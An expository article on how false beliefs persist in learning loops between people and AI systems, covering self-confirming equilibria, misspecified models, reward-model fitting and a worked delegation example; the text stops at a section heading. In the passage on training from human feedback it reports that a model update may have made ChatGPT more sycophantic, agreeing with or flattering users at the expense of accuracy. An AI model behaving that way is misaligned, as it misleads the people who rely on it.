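# Stable mistaken beliefs between humans and AI systems that learn from each other

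## What a stable mistaken belief is

A stable mistaken belief is a false belief that someone keeps because nothing they observe gives them a reason to drop it. The idea comes mainly from economics, where theorists use it to explain how firms, buyers and governments can misjudge their surroundings while paying close attention to results. It applies just as well to people and AI systems that learn from each other, because much of each side's evidence comes from the other's behaviour.

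Suppose a bookkeeper uses an AI assistant to draft letters to clients. She thinks it can't check figures reliably, so she never asks it to. The assistant keeps a record of her preferences, which it updates when she accepts or rejects a suggestion. According to this record, she wants help with wording and resents corrections to her sums, so the assistant only offers wording. Both beliefs are false, because the assistant would catch most of her slips and she would be glad if it did. But the assistant only edits her prose, and she accepts the edits and asks for nothing else. This is what each of them expected, so after a year neither belief has changed.

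### Why observation may fail to correct an error

A single request to check a column of figures would produce evidence that the bookkeeper is wrong. Her belief stops her from making that request, so the evidence never exists.

A mistaken belief can be stable even when the learner reasons faultlessly and has ruled nothing out. In *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*, Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) study a decision maker who picks a number x each period, sees an outcome y = α + βx + noise, and tries to learn α and β. Suppose x is a firm's advertising budget and y is the resulting sales. The truth is α = 1 and β = 3, and a budget of x costs x²/2, so the budget that looks best to the firm equals the β it believes in. A firm that believes α = 3 and β = 2 will choose a budget of 2 and expect sales of 3 + 4 = 7. Actual sales average 1 + 6 = 7, so the forecast is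 right even though the beliefs behind it are wrong. The firm earns an average of 5 a period, when a budget of 3 would earn 5.5.

Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto prove that small fluctuations in the budget generally don't reveal the mistake. If the action responds smoothly to beliefs, and responds to changes in belief that the learner can't check against current data, then for almost every true pair of values the learner fails to find the truth with probability one. A small change in belief makes a small change in the budget, which yields even less information, so learning gradually stops. They include automated systems among the cases covered, such as AI agents to which someone has delegated a recurring decision.

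A learner can also go wrong despite plenty of varied evidence if the truth is not among the possibilities it considers. Suppose the assistant's record had a single setting for how much the bookkeeper likes correction, but she hates it for prose and welcomes it for figures. No value of that setting would describe her accurately, and more data would only help the assistant find the least inaccurate one. Economists call the set of descriptions a learner considers possible its subjective model, and they call the model misspecified when it leaves out the true description. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Epistemic Traps* that AI systems trained on human approval can have this problem, with an internal model that does not distinguish what people agree with from what is correct. A learner with a misspecified model may stay wrong even if it never stops experimenting, as Esponda and Pouzo (2016)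 point out in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*.

The remaining cause is double counting. Suppose the bookkeeper remarks that a client seems to pay late. The assistant stores the remark and, some weeks later, drafts that client an unusually stern reminder. She reads it and concludes that the assistant has noticed the problem too, although the reminder was based on her own remark. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the same mistake across a population. Users treat a language model as an objective third party, although it has learned from people like them. Developers treat users' preferences as an independent source of truth, although the model has already influenced those preferences.

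Double counting is technically a kind of misspecification, because the bookkeeper's picture of the world leaves out the path from her remark to the draft. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) lists correlation neglect as one of the biases its theory covers. Double counting still deserves separate treatment, because she considers both possibilities about the client, "slow" and "prompt", and her mistake is in how she adds up the evidence.

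### Beliefs, updating and best responses

In this theory, a belief is an assignment of probabilities to the descriptions in a learner's subjective model. For an AI system, the word refers only to the probabilities that its choices reflect and implies nothing about inner experience. The prior is the learner's belief before seeing any data.

Bayesian updating is the standard rule for revising a prior. To compare two descriptions, the learner multiplies the odds between them by how much more probable the new observation is under one than under the other. Suppose the bookkeeper starts at even odds that the client is a slow payer, and slow payers are late twice as often as prompt ones. One late payment moves her to 2 to 1, or about 67 per cent. If she then counts the assistant's echo of her own opinion as new evidence of equal strength, she moves to 4 to 1, and a second echo moves her to 8 to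 1, or about 89 per cent, even though the client has paid late only once.

A best response is the action that does best on average given what one believes. In a Nash equilibrium, everyone plays a best response and everyone's beliefs about the others are correct. The bookkeeper and her assistant meet the first condition but not the second. Game theorists call such a state a self-confirming equilibrium, in which people's beliefs fit everything they observe but may be wrong about what they never observe.

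### The best-fitting wrong belief

If the truth is not on a learner's list, it would be useful to know which item on the list the learner will end up believing. The answer depends on a measure of fit called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ q(y) · ln [ q(y) / p(y) ]

Here q(y) is the true probability of outcome y, p(y) is the probability the belief gives it, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes. The result is zero if the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. For a coin with true chance of heads q and believed chance p, it becomes q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)). Swapping the true and believed probabilities can change the result, so the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. If a coin is fair but is believed to land heads nine times in ten, the divergence is 0.511. If it lands heads nine times in ten but is believed to be fair, the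 divergence is 0.368.

Esponda and Pouzo use a coin to show what follows. The coin is fair, but the learner allows only four possible chances of heads.

| Chance of heads the learner allows | KL divergence from the fair coin |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.144 |
| 0.3 | 0.087 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 0.511 |

The figure is smallest for 0.6, so the learner comes to believe that value. Suppose it starts with equal probabilities on all four values and sees 100 tosses, 50 of them heads. The odds of 0.6 against 0.3 are then (0.6 × 0.4)⁵⁰ to (0.3 × 0.7)⁵⁰, or about 794 to 1, and the other two values are much less likely than 0.3. The learner is now 99.9 per cent sure of a false value, and further tosses make it surer.

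After 1,000 tosses, the learner has seen about 500 heads where it expected 600. If the chance of heads really were 0.6, a shortfall that large would occur less than once in a billion tries, so a person who compared forecasts with results could discover the error. But Bayesian updating only compares the options on the list with one another, and doesn't test whether the best of them fits the data well. Esponda and Pouzo state that the learners in their theory do not consider the possibility that their model is wrong, and the stability of the 0.6 belief depends on this assumption. For the advertiser who spends 2, by contrast, no test of fit on its own sales data could expose the error, because its false belief predicts those data perfectly, with a divergence of zero.

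The statistician Robert Berk proved the general result in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966). Under certain conditions, a Bayesian learner's probability ends up on the descriptions with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, even if all of them are false. The modern version adds that the probability on any worse-fitting group of descriptions shrinks exponentially with the number of observations, and shrinks faster the worse the fit. The prior makes no difference in the long run, as long as it gives every description some chance at the start.

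Berk's theorem does not guarantee that belief settles on a single value, because the set can have more than one member. Suppose the same learner allows only 0.25 and 0.75 as the probability of heads. Both have exactly the same divergence from the fair coin, 0.144. Each tail multiplies the odds in favour of 0.25 by three and each head divides them by three, so if the learner starts from even odds, its belief depends only on how far tails are ahead of heads. It is 99.6 per cent sure of 0.25 when tails lead by five, and equally sure of 0.75 when heads lead by five.

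The lead is a random walk with no drift, so it crosses every level infinitely often in both directions, and the learner's belief never settles. The learner is nearly certain most of the time, but it keeps switching between the two false hypotheses. This requires an exact tie between them; if the true chance of heads were 0.51, belief would eventually settle on 0.75.

### Training on human feedback

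AI systems do much of their adapting to people during training on human feedback. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers use people's stated preferences as a proxy because nobody can write down an exact formula for a good answer. A system that has already learned from a large body of text produces two answers to the same request, and a person marks the better one. From many such comparisons, the developers fit a reward model, a second model that scores answers to predict which one a person would choose. In the usual form, given in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), the prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores. Answers with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and an answer that leads by one point has a 73 per cent chance. The developers then adjust the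 system so that it gives high-scoring answers more often. They may gather all the comparisons beforehand or, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, collect more during training, in which case the system's current behaviour affects which answers people judge. Ratings can also come from ordinary use. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as a further reward signal. It later judged that this and other changes may together have made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

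### Where the theory comes from

Economists studied these questions before AI systems existed. In 1973 Frank Hahn, a theorist at Cambridge, proposed that an economy is in equilibrium when learning is "exhausted", meaning that news keeps arriving but no longer leads anyone to revise their theory. Four years later he developed this idea into what he called conjectural equilibrium. Backhouse (2020) explains in *Economic theory in an imperfect world* that, in Hahn's account, people must guess at what prices and quantities they can trade, and the economy is at rest when the signals it generates are consistent with their guesses. The guesses may be partly arbitrary and may remain so in equilibrium.

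In unpublished work from 1973, Kenneth Arrow and Jerry Green distinguished the game people are playing from the game they think they are playing. They asked when the two could coexist and whether learning would lead to that outcome. Neither they nor Hahn made systematic use of Berk's theorem, published seven years earlier.

Game theorists took up the problem of missing evidence in the late 1980s. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Levine and Fudenberg (1993) worked out when self-confirming equilibria are also Nash equilibria. Their players can have a sound model of the game and are wrong only about situations that never arise. In the early 2000s, researchers studied particular errors of interpretation, such as ignoring what other people's actions reveal about their information, but they wrote each error into the definition of equilibrium.

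Esponda and Pouzo's 2016 framework combined these lines of work. In Berk's coin example, the learner's beliefs don't affect the data, but a firm's beliefs affect its prices, which in turn affect its sales data. Esponda and Pouzo therefore looked for states in which each player acts optimally on the available belief that best fits the data produced by that same behaviour. They called such a state a Berk–Nash equilibrium. Nash and self-confirming equilibrium are special cases in which the players' models include the truth. The framework takes the wrong model as given, while newer work, such as *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025), examines which wrong models would survive in competition with better ones.

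### The order of the analysis

To find out whether a particular loop between people and an AI system can sustain a false belief, an analyst must first describe who observes what and who adjusts to whom, because this determines what data each learner will ever get. The next step is to look for a belief that current behaviour never tests. Such a belief may be enough to explain the error, and a well-chosen trial could correct it. If a learner's model leaves out the truth, the KL calculation shows which false belief fits best, although the belief also changes behaviour, which changes the data. Tracing how opinions pass between the parties then shows whether they are more confident than their evidence justifies.

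These steps identify states in which a false belief could persist. Separate theorems address whether learning reaches one of these states and stays there. Sometimes behaviour cycles instead. Most of the theorems assume ideal Bayesian learners, so experiments on real people are needed to judge how far to trust the predictions. Training on human feedback comes next because it can combine all the causes in one process. Detection and repair come last because the remedy depends on the cause. For example, a bookkeeper who has never let her assistant check a figure needs to try it once, but that would not correct a mistaken opinion of the client.

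## Describing who learns what from whom

An analyst can describe a loop by specifying five things for each party: its actions, what it observes after acting, its payoff, its subjective model, and its rule for updating beliefs. Beliefs and behaviour then follow from these, so the analyst can't simply assume whatever belief would explain the outcome. Esponda and Pouzo regard this constraint as the main value of their approach.

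Xu and colleagues fill in such a list for a language model. Its actions are its responses, its observations are ratings or reward scores, and its subjective model is the set of "world models" it can represent. In their version, only the AI system learns. A fixed process turns each response into feedback, so their version can't represent a user whose ratings change as she gets used to the system. Describing a loop in which both sides learn would require two columns, one for the AI system and one for the user.

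### The delegation example

In our delegation example, the bookkeeper gets one hard task each working day, such as an account that won't balance. She either delegates it to her assistant or keeps it. If she keeps it, the assistant either stays silent or offers a worked answer, which she reads and marks as helpful or intrusive.

| | Bookkeeper | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Delegate the task or keep it | If she keeps it, offer a worked answer or stay silent |
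| Observes afterwards | Whether the finished work was right; after an offer, whether the offered answer was right | Whether she delegated; after an offer, how she marked it |
| Payoff | 10 if the work is right, minus 1 for checking a delegated task or 2 for the effort of a kept one; a helpful offer adds 1, an intrusive one takes away 1 | 1 for a helpful offer, −1 for an intrusive one, otherwise 0 |
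| Subjective model | The assistant gets either 30% or 80% of hard tasks right | She finds either 20% or 70% of offers helpful |
| Starting belief | 25% on "80% right" | 40% on "70% helpful" |
| Updating rule | Bayes' rule | Bayes' rule |
| Truth | 80% right | 70% helpful |

She knows that she gets 60 per cent of hard tasks right by herself. Keeping a task is worth 6 − 2 = 4 to her on average if the assistant stays silent, as she expects it to. Delegating is worth 10p − 1, where p is the assistant's chance of being right, so delegating is better when p is above 0.5. She initially expects p to be 0.425. The assistant gains from making offers if she finds more than half of them helpful, and it initially expects that share to be 0.40. Her model and the assistant's both contain the truth, so neither is misspecified.

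We assume here that neither party plans ahead or infers anything from inaction. Each picks whatever seems best today and puts no value on learning something useful for tomorrow. If the assistant took every task she kept as a sign that she dislikes help, or if she took its silence as a sign that it couldn't do the work, the same numbers would lead to different beliefs.

### Leaving out what each party can observe

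When the bookkeeper keeps a task and the assistant stays silent, she learns nothing about how the assistant would have done, so ten such tasks leave her belief in "80% right" at 25 per cent. An analyst who skips the second row might assume that she learns this every day. Ten tasks would then typically show her eight right answers and two wrong ones. Each right answer multiplies the odds in favour of "80% right" by 0.8/0.3, and each wrong one multiplies them by 0.2/0.7. Starting from odds of 1 to 3, she would end at about 70 to 1, or 98.6 per cent sure of the truth, so the analyst would wrongly predict that her mistake disappears within a fortnight.

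*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) makes the related point that an improvement in a new version of a system can remain "economically latent" if workers don't try the tasks it affects and can't draw conclusions about them from the tasks they do try. If an update had raised the assistant's success rate on hard tasks from 30 to 80 per cent last week, the bookkeeper's working day would be the same as before.

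A similar problem arises on the other side if the analyst forgets that the assistant can't see which options the bookkeeper knew she had. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites a 2020 finding by Freedman and colleagues that a system that infers preferences from choices can fail catastrophically if it is wrong about the available options. If the bookkeeper never knew that her assistant could balance accounts, her failure to ask is no evidence that she would dislike the help.

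### What people get wrong about AI systems

People may overrate their own judgement. An interview on the website of MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy describes a fact-checking study that compared how people used an AI system's assessments with how an ideal Bayesian would use them. Most of the gap came from people overrating their own information rather than underrating the AI's.

A bookkeeper who thought she got 95 per cent of hard tasks right would value keeping one at 7.5. She would keep it even if she knew the assistant's true success rate, which makes delegating worth 7. Whether such overconfidence lasts depends on the observation row. A run of mistakes should bring her estimate down if she sees every result, but she could remain overconfident for a long time if mistakes only come to light in an audit years later.

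A different mistake is to predict an AI system's skill on one task from its skill on another as if the system were a person. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) call this human projection in *Human Learning about AI*. Someone who projects assumes that a single level of ability underlies all of the system's results and that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for the system. They therefore see a failure on a task people find easy as proof of low ability.

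Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82 per cent of them and people solved 67 per cent, but ChatGPT's results were uncorrelated with how hard people found each problem. Subjects still expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that were harder for people, though their predictions fell only about half as steeply as their predictions for another person. In a field experiment with a parenting chatbot, they showed parents equally useless answers, some of which misunderstood the question in a less humanlike way than others. The less humanlike misunderstandings lowered parents' beliefs about the chatbot's performance by 80 per cent more. Of the parents who saw them, 39 per cent asked for a link to the chatbot, against 49 per cent of the other parents.

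Projection also affects what people learn from their own delegation. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that a firm that projects will never settle on using AI for only one of two tasks, even when that is the most profitable choice. If AI does better than people on one task, the firm raises its estimate of the AI's ability and expects it to do better on the other too. In an experiment, 117 people made 60 choices between a human and an AI system and saw only the result of the one they picked. The AI was better on hard problems (66 per cent against 23 for the human) and worse on easy ones (66 against 78). When the AI had a name and a human manner, 34 per cent of participants ended up using it for everything, compared with 15 per cent when it appeared as a black box. Yet even with the human manner, 55 per cent arrived at the correct split, which the model rules out for anyone who projects fully. Projection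 seems to be common but to vary in strength, so an analyst shouldn't include it in every user's subjective model.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of whether people changed their view of how a model would answer one question after seeing its answer to another. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they didn't. When they did, a more capable model could end up with a worse record. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who concludes that the second model can do all mathematics will give it single-variable calculus questions, which it gets wrong, and it will have a worse record than a model trusted only with arithmetic. Vafa and colleagues found that where mistakes have serious consequences, larger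 models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people chose to give them. Current models fail in different places, but the finding concerns how people generalise, and there is no obvious reason for that to have changed as fast as the models.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated assistant for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. The assistant had a fixed accuracy for each task. People who rated it 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with a rating 3 to 4 points higher. Some carry-over is sensible if skills tend to go together, so it is a mistake only when people assume a link that doesn't exist. Beliefs about accuracy strongly predicted whether people relied on the assistant. The paper's abstract reports that self-confidence reduced reliance among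 people with the same belief about the AI, but its introduction reports no such effect.

Within each task, people revised their beliefs in the right direction at about half the Bayesian rate. This belongs in the updating row, and it may matter less than it seems. If the bookkeeper gave each result half its proper weight, a right answer would multiply her odds by 1.63 instead of 2.67. She would need about twice as many results to reach the same belief.

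People who double count mistake the assistant's echo of their own opinion for independent agreement. Their subjective model has no link from their earlier remarks to the assistant's later ones.

### What AI systems get wrong about people

To infer what people want from what they choose, a system needs a model of how wants lead to choices. The usual one, Boltzmann rationality, adds a parameter β to the rule by which reward models predict choices from scores:

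P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(r_A − r_B)])

Here r is how much the person values each option and β is a "rationality parameter". When β = 0 the person is equally likely to pick either option, and when β is large they almost always pick the better one. In this model, people make mistakes at random, and large mistakes are rarer than small ones.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases and found that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed inference about what people value far more than the biases did. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small nearby reward because she can't see the large one further away. A system that assumes she can see both infers that she values the small reward nearly as much as the large one.

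Researchers disagree about how accurate the model of the person has to be. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that, for any set of observed actions, it is possible to construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the system assumes but whose values the system still gets badly wrong. The construction places the person's quirks at precisely the actions that the system observes, which is unlikely to happen by accident. The paper also proves a bound on the error under an assumption called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that raising the value of an option never makes a person turn away from it. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the inferred values is at most 2/c times the average KL divergence between the person's real and assumed behaviour, where c measures how sharply the observed behaviour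 singles out one set of values. In simulations, and in a moon-landing game with data from ten people, the error in the inferred values shrank as the model of the player improved.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much more pessimistic than Hong and colleagues. They disagree most about the discount factor γ, the weight a person gives to a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. According to Hong and colleagues, a small error in γ causes at most a proportionally small error in behaviour, and hence in the inferred values. Skalse and Abate prove that no error in γ is small enough to guarantee a small error in the inferred values.

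Their proof uses the fact that some changes to a person's rewards don't affect her behaviour. Give every situation s a number Φ(s), and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is her discount factor. Over a whole course of action these additions cancel, apart from a constant fixed by the starting point. A person with the added rewards therefore acts exactly like one without them, and a system that observes either draws the same conclusion. But if the system assumes a slightly different discount factor, the additions no longer cancel in its calculations. Each step leaves a remainder of Φ(s′) times the difference between the two factors. With a difference of 0.001 and a Φ of 10,000, the remainder is 10, and Φ can be arbitrarily large. So the system must be badly wrong about at least one of the two people.

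Both results are correct under their own assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that the data point to a single set of values, and their experiments left only one number unknown, such as the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function and want a guarantee that covers even the worst case. They also object to measuring error by the distance between two sets of numbers, because tiny rewards and their opposites are close together but lead to opposite behaviour. The optimistic result is probably the better guide for an assistant with a few adjustable settings, but a large reward model has many more ways to be wrong.

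Skalse and Abate do find one harmless error. A wrong value of β scales all the inferred values by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged. That holds if β is the same for every choice, but raters don't attend equally to everything. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) works out what happens when attention varies between comparisons. Suppose answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. Raters favour the better answer in every pair, but C's flaw is obvious only when C is compared with B. The log-odds are then ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, where ε is a small number. No single set of scores fits all three, because A's lead over C would have to be the sum of the other two leads, 6ε. With C's score set to zero, the best fit gives A a score of 8ε/3 and B a score of 10ε/3. The reward model ranks B first, although raters preferred A in both of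 its comparisons, and more data of the same kind won't change that.

Xing looked for the same kind of inconsistency in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. The inconsistency accounted for 4.2 per cent of the variation in the votes, compared with about 2.5 per cent expected by chance. The excess is statistically significant but small, and pooling different raters and questions could also produce it. So the reversal has been proven possible, but how often it happens in practice is unknown.

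Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) try to use the variation in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. A language model estimates how likely it is that a known bias influenced each judgement, and the training procedure lowers β for the judgements that seem biased. When three out of four judgements in the data favoured the biased answer, a model trained this way chose the unbiased answer more often than one trained in the usual way. However, the researchers generated the biased judgements themselves from datasets of known biases, so the method has not yet been tested on errors that nobody has catalogued.

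A system can also be wrong about whether a person is trying to teach it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) use the example of a robot that watches someone walk and wants to know whether walking on the grass is allowed. If the grass is allowed, a person who just wants to get somewhere uses it half the time, but a person who wants to teach the robot always uses it. Suppose the robot starts at even odds and sees the person take the pavement. It becomes 67 per cent sure that the grass is forbidden if it assumes the person is just walking, but certain if it assumes the person is teaching.

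Milli and Dragan prove that a robot that wrongly assumes a person is teaching it never does better than a robot that wrongly takes a teacher's actions literally. Their proof has three steps. With a teacher, a robot that expects teaching does at least as well as a robot that takes actions literally. The literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with an ordinary person, because teaching is meant to help it. With an ordinary person, the literal robot does at least as well as the one that expects teaching. In data from 60 people, the literal robot did slightly better even with those who were trying to teach, though the difference was not significant. By the same reasoning, the bookkeeper's assistant should be slow to treat a task the bookkeeper keeps as a message to it.

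They also found that a model that predicts people's actions more accurately can lead to worse inferences about what those people want. Hong and colleagues expect inferences to improve steadily as models of people improve, but they proved only that the upper bound on the error falls. The error itself can rise for a while even as the bound falls.

All these methods treat a person's values as fixed, and usually her knowledge too. In a loop, the system's own behaviour changes what she knows and may change what she wants. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption of fixed knowledge and studies a person who is still learning how to get what she wants. Knowing that she will eventually do well isn't enough to recover her preferences, because she may never reveal how she ranks the options she rejects. The paper gives guarantees for the case where she is Boltzmann-rational,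 but by its own account this would require her to estimate the value of every action perfectly, which a learner can't do. The bookkeeper's assistant faces a small version of this problem. The bookkeeper keeps hard tasks for herself because of what she believes about the assistant's skill. If the assistant concluded that she simply prefers to do them, it would overlook how its own silence had affected her choices.

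### When a network counts as a best-fitting learner

The theory of best-fitting beliefs describes Bayesian learners, but developers train large networks by adjusting them to reduce a loss. For a network that predicts outcomes, the usual loss is cross-entropy:

−Σ q(y) ln p(y) = −Σ q(y) ln q(y) + KL

As before, q is the true probability and p the predicted one. The first term on the right measures the randomness of the world, which the network can't affect, so it can reduce the loss only by reducing the KL divergence. For the learner who thinks a fair coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the loss is about 0.71, of which 0.69 is the coin's randomness and 0.02 is the divergence. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the network would end up at the best fit within its model class, as Berk's Bayesian does.

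Reward models come closest to this ideal. Developers fit them to comparisons with a loss of this kind, and Xing notes that a fixed list of answers has a single best set of scores. Real training departs from the ideal in several ways. Optimisation may stop before it reaches the best fit. Limited data may misrepresent the true frequencies, and the training set hardly constrains predictions about inputs unlike those it contains. Regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme settings, changes which predictions are best. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.9 and the network predicts it through a single number w, the log-odds. If developers add a penalty of 0.05w² to the loss, the best prediction becomes 0.78, even with unlimited data and a network that can represent 0.9 exactly.

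The finished assistant differs because reinforcement learning has adjusted it to earn high scores, and it need not end up with an accurate model of anything. The convergence theorem that Xu and colleagues rely on assumes that a learner's beliefs concentrate on the best-fitting descriptions and that its actions become optimal given those beliefs. Both assumptions need to be tested for language models.

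An assistant can also learn from the conversation or the notes in its prompt, without any change to its network. Some researchers make a good case that this is approximate Bayesian updating. Suppose developers train a network on sequences of coin tosses, half from coins that land heads 25 per cent of the time and half from coins that land heads 75 per cent of the time. After one head, the prediction with the lowest loss is a 62.5 per cent chance of another head, which is also what Bayes' rule gives if the two kinds of coin start out equally likely. A network that predicts such sequences well must therefore behave as if it were updating, with the mix of coins in its training data as its prior.

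But this argument applies only to sequences like those in training, and only if nobody has since adjusted the network for another purpose. Bayes' rule also has a testable implication, which is that a Bayesian who receives independent pieces of evidence reaches the same belief whatever their order. Horter and colleagues, however, had to show their judging model each pair of answers in both orders to offset its bias towards one position. For some kinds of bias, the model's judgements were systematically backwards, so the researchers had to reverse them.

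To find lasting errors, it is enough that the assistant moves towards descriptions that fit its data better and eventually stays near the best of them, even if it doesn't follow Bayes' rule exactly. An analyst can check this by feeding the assistant a long record with known frequencies, in several orders, and seeing where its predictions settle. If the predictions depend on the order, or drift with the length of the record, "Bayes' rule" is the wrong entry for the assistant's column.

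## Finding beliefs that are never tested

Once an analyst knows what each party observes, they next look for beliefs that support current behaviour but that none of those observations could contradict. The main tool is self-confirming equilibrium, which Levine and Fudenberg defined in 1993.

### The definition

In game theory, a strategy covers every point at which a player might have to choose, including points that never arise. Chance counts as an extra player called Nature, whose moves include whether a piece of work turns out right. Let σ stand for the strategies that everyone actually follows, and μᵢ for player i's beliefs about the strategies of the others and of Nature. In the version that Fudenberg and Levine (2009) give in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique*, σ is a self-confirming equilibrium if each player i has beliefs μᵢ such that:

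(a) player i's strategy is a best response to μᵢ, and

(b) μᵢ is correct at every decision point that play under σ reaches with positive probability.

Economists call an event on-path if it happens under current behaviour, and off-path if it would require someone to act differently. Condition (b) lets players be wrong about anything off-path. Nash equilibrium requires correct beliefs at every decision point, so every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming, but some self-confirming equilibria are not Nash.

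This definition assumes one person in each role. A looser version for large populations lets people in the same role hold different beliefs, as long as each person is right about the results of her own actions. If a thousand bookkeepers can use the same assistant, some may delegate work to it and know how good it is, while others keep doing the work themselves and remain convinced that the assistant is poor.

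### When the outcome differs from Nash equilibrium

If all players choose at the same time, nobody's choice is off-path. The two concepts then coincide, as the lecture slides *Self-confirming equilibrium (SCE)* point out. They can differ when some choices arise only after others.

Suppose two business partners have a dispute that either could send to an arbitrator anonymously. Winning is worth 3, losing 0, and leaving the matter alone 1. Each thinks the arbitrator would favour the other, so neither files. At least one partner has an even or better chance of winning, which makes filing worth at least 1.5 on average to that partner, but neither finds this out without a ruling. In a Nash equilibrium, both would know the arbitrator's leanings, and at least one would file.

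Fudenberg and Levine list four causes of outcomes that no Nash equilibrium would produce. Two players may disagree about a third. A player may believe that the off-path choices of two others are linked when they are independent. People in the same role may hold different beliefs, like the thousand bookkeepers. Players may also be wrong about Nature, which is the only one of the four causes that can apply with one person and one assistant.

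The 1993 paper also claimed that self-confirming equilibria with suitable beliefs have Nash outcomes if they meet a general condition called consistency. *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) gives a counterexample and proves the result under a stricter condition. The original conclusion still holds for games in which everyone can tell who departed from expected play. Every two-player game meets that requirement, but the anonymous complaint does not.

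### Solving the delegation example

In the delegation example, keeping a hard task was worth 4 to the bookkeeper and delegating it was worth 10p − 1, where p is the assistant's chance of being right. Adding 1 to both values and then dividing them by 10 doesn't change her choice. Keeping the task is now worth 0.5 and delegating it is worth p, so a delegated task is worth 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.

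Suppose she now considers every success rate between 0 and 1, instead of only two. Her prior is Beta(3,7), as if she had started with almost no opinion and then seen three successes and seven failures. She therefore estimates the success rate at 30 per cent, although the true rate is 80 per cent. The assistant's payoffs are unchanged, but it now estimates that she has a 20 per cent chance of accepting an offer. The true chance is still 70 per cent, because seeing a worked answer would change her mind.

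She values delegating at 0.3 and doing the task herself at 0.5, so she keeps it. The assistant values an offer at 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 and silence at zero, so it stays silent. Each expects the other to do this, so both conditions hold and neither learns anything. If they knew the truth, she would value delegating at 0.8 and the assistant would value an offer at 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Her mistake leaves her 0.3 worse off on every hard task.

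This is not a Nash outcome, because someone who knew the true success rate would delegate. It would still be a Nash outcome if the assistant were the only one mistaken. If the assistant really were right only 30 per cent of the time, there would be a Nash equilibrium in which she plans to dismiss most offers and the assistant makes none.

If she delegated n tasks and 80 per cent succeeded, her estimate would become:

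(3 + 0.8n) / (10 + n)

This exceeds 0.5 when 0.3n is greater than 2, so seven tasks are enough and bring her to 0.506. Because actual results come in whole numbers, she needs at least five more successes than failures. Five successes in a row would be enough, and the chance of that is 33 per cent. On average, she would need a little over eight tasks.

Seven worked answers from the assistant would have the same effect, because she sees whether each one is right. The assistant might take longer to correct its own belief. If its estimate of 20 per cent carried as much weight as her prior, as if it had already seen two offers accepted and eight dismissed, it would need to make more than fifteen offers before concluding that they were worth making.

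### Using what players know about each other's goals

Self-confirming equilibrium allows any off-path belief, even one that attributes absurd behaviour to another player. *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) rules out some of these beliefs by assuming that players know something about each other's payoffs. In the paper's simplest example, the first player avoids a move because she fears a response that would hurt the second player too. If she knew his payoffs, she would realise that he would never respond that way.

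Their refinement, rationalizable self-confirming equilibrium, starts with a set of possible versions of each player, each consisting of a strategy and the beliefs behind it. Each version must fit the behaviour that everyone observes. Its strategy must also be optimal at every decision point that the strategy itself doesn't rule out. A player's beliefs about someone else must be a mixture of that person's possible versions. Players must therefore take into account that the others have seen the same history and are drawing conclusions from it.

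Dekel and colleagues don't require a player to behave optimally after she has departed from her expected strategy, because her departure may mean that others have misjudged what she wants. They show that predictions that require optimality everywhere can fail if players have even a slight doubt about each other's payoffs. Predictions based on their weaker requirement still hold under such doubts, as long as doubts about one player's payoffs are independent of doubts about another's.

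In the delegation example, this could remove the assistant's error. If the assistant knew that the bookkeeper values correct answers, and knew how often its own answers are correct, it could work out without making an offer that she would accept most of them. It would still need an accurate picture of her goals, which are often uncertain. The bookkeeper's error would remain, because she can't learn how well the assistant balances accounts from knowing what it gains from an offer.

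### What patience can correct

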